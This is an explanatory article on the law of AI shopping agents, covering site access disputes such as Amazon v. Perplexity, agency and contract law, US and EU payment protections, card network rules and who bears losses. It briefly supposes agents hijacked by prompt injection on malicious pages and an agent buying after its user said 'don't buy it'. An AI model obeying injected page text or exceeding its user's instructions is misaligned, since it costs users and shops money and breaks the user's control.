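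One of Amazon's own shopping agents, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' sites. Amazon says that Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so Amazon is asking Meta to follow a rule that it already applies to its own agent. But a small brand that opts out of Buy for Me only stops shoppers from reaching one brand through one agent, whereas if a store as large as Amazon refuses every agent except its own, many people will end up using Amazon's agent whether or not they think it is the best.

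A retailer is normally free to choose its business partners, and wanting to protect its advertising income is lawful. The competition argument is therefore stronger as a reason to change the law for very large platforms than as proof that Amazon has broken it.

### The danger of using criminal law

Civil liberties groups sided with Perplexity in the appeal mainly because of the law Amazon had invoked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in April. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) explains their concern that Amazon's interpretation of the law would discourage journalism and public-interest research. Reporters and researchers often use automated tools to study websites whose owners would prefer that they didn't.

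*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other groups joined, also supported Perplexity. The court quoted the brief's point that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. In its own brief, Perplexity warned that platforms could use criminal law to block competing technology that their users choose to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026).

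The warning applies to more than shopping agents. Password managers fill in login forms, ad blockers change what a page displays, and screen readers interpret pages for people who can't see them. If a website could make it a crime to use any of these tools by objecting to it, a private company would be deciding which of its visitors' actions are crimes.

This is the most persuasive argument on the users' side, and websites lose fairly little by accepting it. Amazon lost its injunction in August and still blocked Muse in September. Amazon could refuse the agent without anyone treating Muse's users as hackers. The websites that lose most are those that can't detect an agent or keep up with an operator that evades each new barrier, because a contract with the customer is a poor substitute for a claim against the operator.

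### A right to delegate

Courts can decide whether an operator has broken existing law, but they are unlikely to create a general right to send an agent. Pattison and colleagues propose such a right as part of a bargain. It would normally let an agent go wherever its user may, unless the agent threatened concrete harm.

The case for a right to use an agent is strongest where people have no good alternative. Someone with a disability may find an agent much easier to use than a crowded checkout page, and a person who has to use a particular website for work or benefits can't go elsewhere. The right would also stop a large platform from refusing agents just because they ignore its advertisements.

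The main difficulty is the assumption that an agent should have the same access as its user. A person makes a few requests a minute and notices some obvious mistakes. An agent may work much faster and follow a stranger's instructions, so giving it the same access could create more risk. A website could limit the agent's speed or require extra confirmation for purchases, which would probably satisfy the proposed test. But someone would have to decide whether a claimed security problem is a concrete harm or an excuse, and a small shop may not be able to afford that dispute.

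Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in Congress on July 21, 2026, after a draft in June. The bill would create a legal right to delegate. It has a threshold of 50 million users, provides for registration, and sets out duties to users, including rules on records and revocation. It also allows refusals in some cases. The bill is still a proposal, so it does not currently give anyone a right to send Muse to Amazon.

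The list of permitted refusals may matter as much as the right itself. If the bill let a platform refuse any agent it considered insecure, Amazon could make much the same objections to Muse as it does now. If the bill allowed too few refusals, a platform might have to admit an agent with a known weakness. Davis Wright Tremaine's warning about prompt injection applies here, because a hijacked agent would still have a real user's permission.

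Registration would give websites someone to contact when an agent causes trouble. But if the process is expensive or slow, it could favor large operators, and a person who runs a homemade agent might be unable in practice to use their right to delegate.

Luitel's objection about unconnected records also applies here, because a platform could admit a registered agent without being able to tell whether the user had asked for a purchase or only a search.

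## Who bears the loss when an agent does what the user did not intend?

If a shop lets the agent use its site and ships the unwanted shirt, someone has to bear the loss, which may be the full $33.90 or only the postage if the shop takes the shirt back. The user can deny that they have a contract with the shop, ask the bank to reverse the payment, or claim the money from the operator. Different rules govern each claim, so the user may lose one and win another.

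### Does the agent's order bind the user?

When people shop through a human assistant, agency law determines whether the assistant's order binds them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. Under that definition, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act for the principal and under the principal's control. The agent can then make contracts on the principal's behalf.

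Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent. An assistant told to "find a shirt, but don't buy it" has no actual authority to buy one. Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads an outsider to believe. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may agree to new products for the bar. If the owner made her the manager, the distributor can reasonably believe her, even if the owner had privately told her not to buy anything. The owner would then have to pay the distributor and could try to recover the money from the manager.

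An AI shopping agent has no money of its own, so no one can recover a loss from it. It also isn't an agent in the legal sense, because the Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Desai and Riedl want the law to keep treating it that way. They use agency law to identify problems, such as agents that exceed their authority, and prefer to prevent them by limiting what the software can do. They also find that computer science has neglected a human agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and argue that developers should train models to respect those duties.

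The operator is a company, so it could be the user's legal agent. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) concludes that agency law applies if the AI agent's acts count as those of a legal person, and that otherwise the law has no recognized framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. An operator that was the user's legal agent would owe the user a fiduciary duty to put the user's interests first within the scope of the job. It could breach this duty by steering users to shops that pay it a commission. But a court would first have to find that the operator had agreed to act as the user's agent, not just to supply software.

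### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law, covers automated orders. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every US state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia. Under UETA, two programs can make a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. The official comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. If a company sets its computer to order supplies when stock runs low, the order is the company's, just as if an employee had typed it.

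The user therefore can't escape the shirt order just by showing that no person clicked the button. But UETA's drafters were thinking of programs that stay within preset instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the law differently if programs began to act autonomously. The stock computer does what its owner set it to do, whereas an agent that buys after its user said "don't buy it" does the opposite, so it is hard to infer an intention to buy from the user's decision to use it. The shop could reply that it received an order from a signed-in customer and could not have known about the instruction.

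UETA also lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a shop's automated system cancel the order if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must promptly tell the shop, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. For example, someone who types 1,000 when they mean 100 may be able to cancel if the shop never showed a confirmation screen. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10* is one state's version of this rule.

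This rule doesn't fit an agent's mistake well. The official comments limit it to mistakes by individuals and leave a program's mistakes to other rules, mainly the general law of mistake. A user could argue that if the law treats the agent's order as theirs, it should treat the agent's mistake as theirs too. Even then, most checkouts show a confirmation page, so the user would have to persuade a court that a page only the agent saw gave them no chance to correct the mistake.

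Another part of the same section may become more useful. It lets the user cancel an order if the user and the shop had agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, only the shop failed to follow it, and the procedure would have caught the error. A shop that agreed to check signed mandates but didn't could lose under this rule.

The general law of mistake sometimes lets a buyer out of a contract when the seller had reason to know something was wrong. That might help a user whose agent orders a thousand pizzas, a feared case that Desai and Riedl mention, but an order for one medium shirt gives the shop no such warning. The user can also lose a good argument against the purchase by keeping and wearing the shirt, because accepting the benefit of an unauthorized purchase may count as approving it.

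### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from American consumers' bank accounts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the law typically caps a consumer's loss from unauthorized debit card transactions at $500, though a consumer who reports late can lose more.

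A transfer is "unauthorized" only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1005* excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device" (a card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer), until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorized. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer "fully liable".

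The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reads the rule the same way for software, treating a payment as authorized if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even when the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The usual protection for unauthorized transfers probably doesn't apply, because the consumer gave the agent access and asked for a filter.

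The shirt user has two arguments that the filter buyer lacks. First, the CFPB's comment describes a consumer who hands over the device and also grants authority to make transfers, but this user authorized the agent only to search. Second, the user may never have given the agent a card, because the shop had stored it and the agent had only a login cookie. A bank could answer that the regulation itself requires only that the consumer supplied the means of payment, and that access to an account with a stored card is enough. The user's reading is reasonable, but it would be unwise to rely on it when giving an agent a debit card.

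Regulation E also counts an "incorrect" transfer as an error that a bank must investigate. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly bear the losses from agents' mistakes under these rules. That seems unlikely when the agent chose the wrong goods but the bank sent the right amount to the right shop.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the equivalent for credit cards, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Its definition of unauthorized use is worse for the user in one respect. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a purchase is unauthorized only if the buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The CFPB's comments again hold the cardholder responsible for a family member or co-worker who exceeds their permission, until the cardholder notifies the card issuer.

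State law decides whether apparent authority exists. In a 2004 D.C. Circuit case, a company disputed charges an employee made on its American Express account. Both sides agreed that the employee had neither actual nor implied authority, but the court held that the company had created apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills after American Express sent it statements listing the charges. By the same reasoning, a user who pays for an agent's odd purchases month after month may find it harder to dispute the next one.

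Regulation Z gives the user more protection when the complaint is about the goods. A cardholder who can't settle a dispute with a shop can raise the same complaint against the card issuer and withhold the unpaid amount. But the purchase must normally exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of their address. The $33.90 shirt is too cheap to qualify. The user would also need a valid complaint against the shop, which sent exactly what the agent ordered.

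A separate procedure for billing errors has no $50 minimum and covers goods that the consumer did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin's article, which Mondaq republished, says this makes it easier for credit card users to back out of an agent's purchase, and that the merchant bears the loss in practice. It also warns that people who just dislike what the agent chose have an incentive to describe the problem as a failed delivery. A user who refuses the parcel has a more honest case, and probably a better one, than someone who opens it and decides they don't like the product.

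### Business payments

Consumer protections largely do not apply when a company's agent sends a wire transfer or another commercial payment order. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss even if it did not authorize the payment.

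Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers, and the agent sends $40,000 to a new account number on a fake invoice, using the agreed login and security code. The company can sometimes shift the loss to the bank by proving that the person behind the payment neither worked for the company nor got access through it. That is hard to prove when the company itself gave the agent access.

The company can better protect itself by agreeing with the bank in writing, in advance, that any payment to a new payee needs a second person's approval. Article 4A also requires the bank to follow written restrictions it has agreed to, so if it accepted the $40,000 payment without that approval, it would normally bear the loss. Putting the restriction only in the agent's instructions would not shift the loss to the bank, because the bank never sees them.

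### Europe's rules on authentication and refunds

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which is still in force, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after the customer reports it. The UK has similar rules. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, or all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. If the bank did not require strong customer authentication, the customer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

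Strong customer authentication combines two different kinds of evidence, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so approval of €30 for one shop can't be used to pay another shop or a higher price. This protects users against changed payments better than a general login does. The approval doesn't cover the item, so it doesn't protect a user who approves €30 for a blue shirt and receives a green one.

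Regulation E makes the consumer responsible because they supplied the credentials, whereas under European law the bank must show that the customer consented to the payment. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. But the bank can argue that the customer was grossly negligent to share the credentials at all. That argument seems weak if the customer used a well-known agent as its operator intended, and much stronger if they pasted a banking password into an unfamiliar chatbot.

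Another European refund rule could help when an agent overspends. If the customer authorized a payment through a shop without approving the exact amount, and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected, they can ask for a refund within eight weeks. A user who expected to pay about €30 might recover an €80 charge. It is unclear whether a limit set in an agent's app would count as this kind of authorization. The rule also doesn't help with a cheap but unwanted shirt, and the EU's 14-day right to withdraw from an online purchase is a much simpler remedy in that case.

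Pinsent Masons reports that shopping agents raise particular problems for strong authentication, which assumes that a person is there to respond. Visa used passkeys for every purchase in its European agent program to support compliance. The EU's pending Payment Services Regulation would require banks to refund some victims of fraudsters who pose as the bank. Chargeflow reports that the UK Treasury has opened a consultation on agentic payments, and it found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

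### What the card networks require

Card networks normally distinguish between payments the cardholder starts and payments a merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's purchase fits neither category well. The user isn't present to answer a security prompt. The agent may also have chosen a shop the user has never dealt with, so there is no earlier agreement.

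Visa has started to write separate rules for agent payments and released a framework on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin reports that a company that provides agent payments must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of the transaction. A company that follows these rules can avoid Visa's fines, but a user can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

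Visa also puts much of the risk on the cardholder. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a rule that makes the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The newsletter also says providers must get the cardholder to acknowledge this responsibility and must keep order confirmations for 120 days. Visa explains that its rules govern the banks and other financial institutions in its network, so this rule binds users mainly through the terms they accept. The rule can't override Regulation E or Regulation Z.

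Mastercard's public processing rules still don't mention AI agents. FBT Gibbons says Mastercard handles them through programs such as Agent Pay, which bans agents from using stored cards and so would have made the shirt harder to buy.

Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for an agent that misunderstood its user. In a chargeback, the card issuer takes a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank, which usually takes it from the merchant. According to TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, Mastercard's May 2026 chargeback guide has no agent-specific code, and Visa still handles disputed online purchases under its existing categories. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, Visa's Birwadker describes the unresolved case of a customer who asks for a blue bag and gets a black one. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*,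 the payment processor Worldpay likewise considers liability among merchants, issuers and agent platforms largely unresolved beyond straightforward fraud.

### What the terms of service can and can't do

Operators usually limit their liability in their terms of service. OpenAI's US terms in 2025 capped it at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A $100 cap would cover an unwanted shirt but not an expensive flight. Even to recover that much, the user must first show that OpenAI is liable for the loss.

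Target's terms treat whatever its shopping agent buys as authorized by the customer. This rule may settle a dispute between the customer and Target over an ordinary mistake. The rule is much less convincing if a thief takes over the agent, or if the agent buys something after Target has received an instruction to stop.

Consumer law puts several limits on such terms:

- Consumers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a shop's terms can't remove the bank's duty to refund a transfer that is unauthorized under Regulation E.
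- A card agreement can reduce a consumer's liability for unauthorized use under Regulation Z but can't raise it above $50.
- UETA doesn't let a shop contract out of the right to correct a mistake made with its automated system.
- In the EU, an unfair standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage.

A clause can still affect these rights indirectly. Protection under Regulation Z depends on whether the agent had authority, and a customer's acceptance of Target's terms makes that authority easier to prove. The law prevents Target from removing the protection for unauthorized purchases, but it does much less to stop Target's terms from influencing which purchases count as unauthorized.

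The law gives least guidance on the user's claim against the operator. Goodwin expects courts to decide it case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In one of its examples, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags before the connecting flight. A court could reasonably treat enough time to make the connection as an implied term of the request, because no sensible person would think it necessary to ask for it. Asking the user to review every detail would reduce such disputes, but Goodwin notes that it would also make the agent less attractive.

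### Four purchases

The table assumes that an American consumer paid with a credit card and that the shop is not also the operator.

| What happened | Who pays first | Who can recover from whom | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a blue shirt under $30 and got a green one for $28 | The user | The user from the shop if it accepts returns, and perhaps from the operator | Fairly settled that the payment was authorized; open against the operator |
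| The user said "don't buy it", and the agent bought it | The user, unless the issuer accepts a dispute | The user from the operator; the issuer from the shop through a chargeback | Unsettled |
| A malicious page caused the purchase | The issuer if a thief used stolen card details; otherwise perhaps the user | The issuer from the shop; the user from the thief or perhaps the operator | Fairly settled for stolen details; unsettled if the agent placed the order |
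| The agent bought a shirt after the user had revoked its permission | The issuer if the user had notified it; otherwise probably the user | The issuer from the shop; the user from an operator that ignored the notice | Fairly settled once the issuer knows; less settled if only the operator knows |

A user who wanted a blue shirt and received a green one will probably gain more from returning it than from a legal claim. The agent had permission to buy a shirt, so the payment was authorized even though the color was wrong. If the shop had advertised the shirt as blue, the user would have a good complaint against the shop. If the agent selected green by mistake, the shop did nothing wrong, and few people will pursue their remaining claim against the operator for perhaps $6 in postage.

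The purchase against instructions is a harder case because the agent had access but no permission to buy. The user's best evidence is the operator's own log, which contains the words "don't buy it". That record makes the user's claim against the operator stronger than in the first case, though a liability cap or an arbitration clause may make the claim less useful. The card issuer might refund the user as a courtesy and charge the payment back to the shop. The shop would then lose the payment, and might not get the shirt back, because of a mistake it had no way to detect.

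If a malicious page tricks the agent into revealing the user's card number and a thief uses it, the purchase is unauthorized. Under the CFPB's comments on Regulation Z, the cardholder owes nothing, not even $50, when someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card. Debit card users have similar protection, because the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* count transfers made with fraudulently obtained credentials as unauthorized.

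If the page instead tricks the agent into placing an order itself, a debit card user may have a weaker claim than a credit card user because the two regulations are worded differently. For credit cards, the comment on Regulation Z includes a transaction that someone "otherwise initiated" through fraud, which could cover a criminal who manipulates an agent. For debit cards, the equivalent comment on Regulation E mentions only a person who obtained the access device through fraud. If the shop was fake and never sent anything, a credit card user can also dispute the charge for non-delivery without proving anything about the agent.

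When an agent makes a purchase after the user has revoked its permission, who bears the loss depends heavily on whom the user told. Pressing "disconnect" in the agent's app may end the agent's actual authority, but it doesn't give the bank or card issuer the notice that ends the user's responsibility under Regulations E and Z. If the shop still lists the agent as a trusted app, the agent's apparent authority may survive too. The user then has a strong claim against the operator, which knew that permission had ended and could have stopped the agent.

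All four answers could be worse for a user whose agent paid in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a Coinbase protocol that lets an agent pay a website directly. x402 has no chargeback process, so the user would have to rely on the shop's goodwill or sue to get the money back.

### Who should bear the loss?

Judges and economists often favor placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take precautions, but only those that cost less than the harm.

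Suppose people ask an operator's agent to search for products 10 million times, and one search in 1,000 ends in a purchase the user had forbidden. If each of those costs $10 in postage and handling, the total loss is

10,000 × $10 = $100,000

Suppose also that the operator could block these purchases for $50,000. If users prevented them by watching each search for a minute, they would spend about 167,000 hours, worth about $1.67 million at $10 an hour. If 2,000 shops each spent $500 on an extra confirmation step for agents, the total would be $1 million. The operator could prevent the purchases for far less than users or shops could, though all of these figures are invented and a real block would also stop some purchases that users wanted.

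The case for charging the user is that they chose to delegate, enjoy the convenience and know their own wishes best. If someone else always paid, users would have less reason to give clear instructions, and some would lie about what they had asked for. This argument is good for the green shirt, because the user could have prevented the mistake by typing "blue only", while the operator would have had to guess how much the color mattered.

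The argument that users should bear the loss because they could have prevented it is weak when they gave a clear instruction. Their only further precaution is to supervise the agent, which people do badly and which defeats the purpose of having one. Users also can't inspect the model or test it on thousands of purchases. Desai and Riedl mention that Air Canada was held responsible for a chatbot that offered a customer a price the airline didn't want to give. That case is a poor reason to hold users responsible for their agents, because Air Canada could test its chatbot before putting it on its website. In that respect, the operator of a shopping agent is closer to the airline than the user is.

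Operators can also spread the cost. In the example, paying for every forbidden purchase would add one cent to the cost of a search. The operator could use the conversation log to refute most false claims that a user had said "don't buy it". American Express plans to offer protection against some agent errors, which suggests that companies think they can price this risk.

Broad liability for operators would have drawbacks. An operator that had to refund every disappointing choice might ask for approval at every step or refuse to buy anything unusual. Large companies could absorb a few expensive mistakes that might bankrupt a small developer. For someone who writes and runs their own agent, the operator and the user are the same person. These objections are a good reason to exclude matters of taste from the operator's liability, but not to excuse an operator whose agent does what its user expressly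 forbade. The proposed AI AGENT Act includes duties to users, but for now users mostly have to rely on contract or negligence law.

In most cases the website is the least responsible party, because it received a valid order but not the user's instruction to the agent. Making websites pay for every agent's mistake would give shops another reason to block agents, and small shops would suffer most. Goodwin points out that large merchants can use contracts to move this risk onto the agent platform, while small ones usually lack the bargaining power. Under today's chargeback system, a small shop can therefore pay for a much larger company's error.

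The website should pay when it could have prevented the loss and didn't. For example, a shop should pay if it ignored a signed spending limit, hid a subscription in its checkout, or left malicious text in its reviews after someone had reported it. It should also pay if it refuses to cancel an order that hasn't shipped. If the user reports the mistake ten minutes after the agent bought a shirt, cancelling costs the shop almost nothing, while sending the shirt out and taking it back costs postage both ways.
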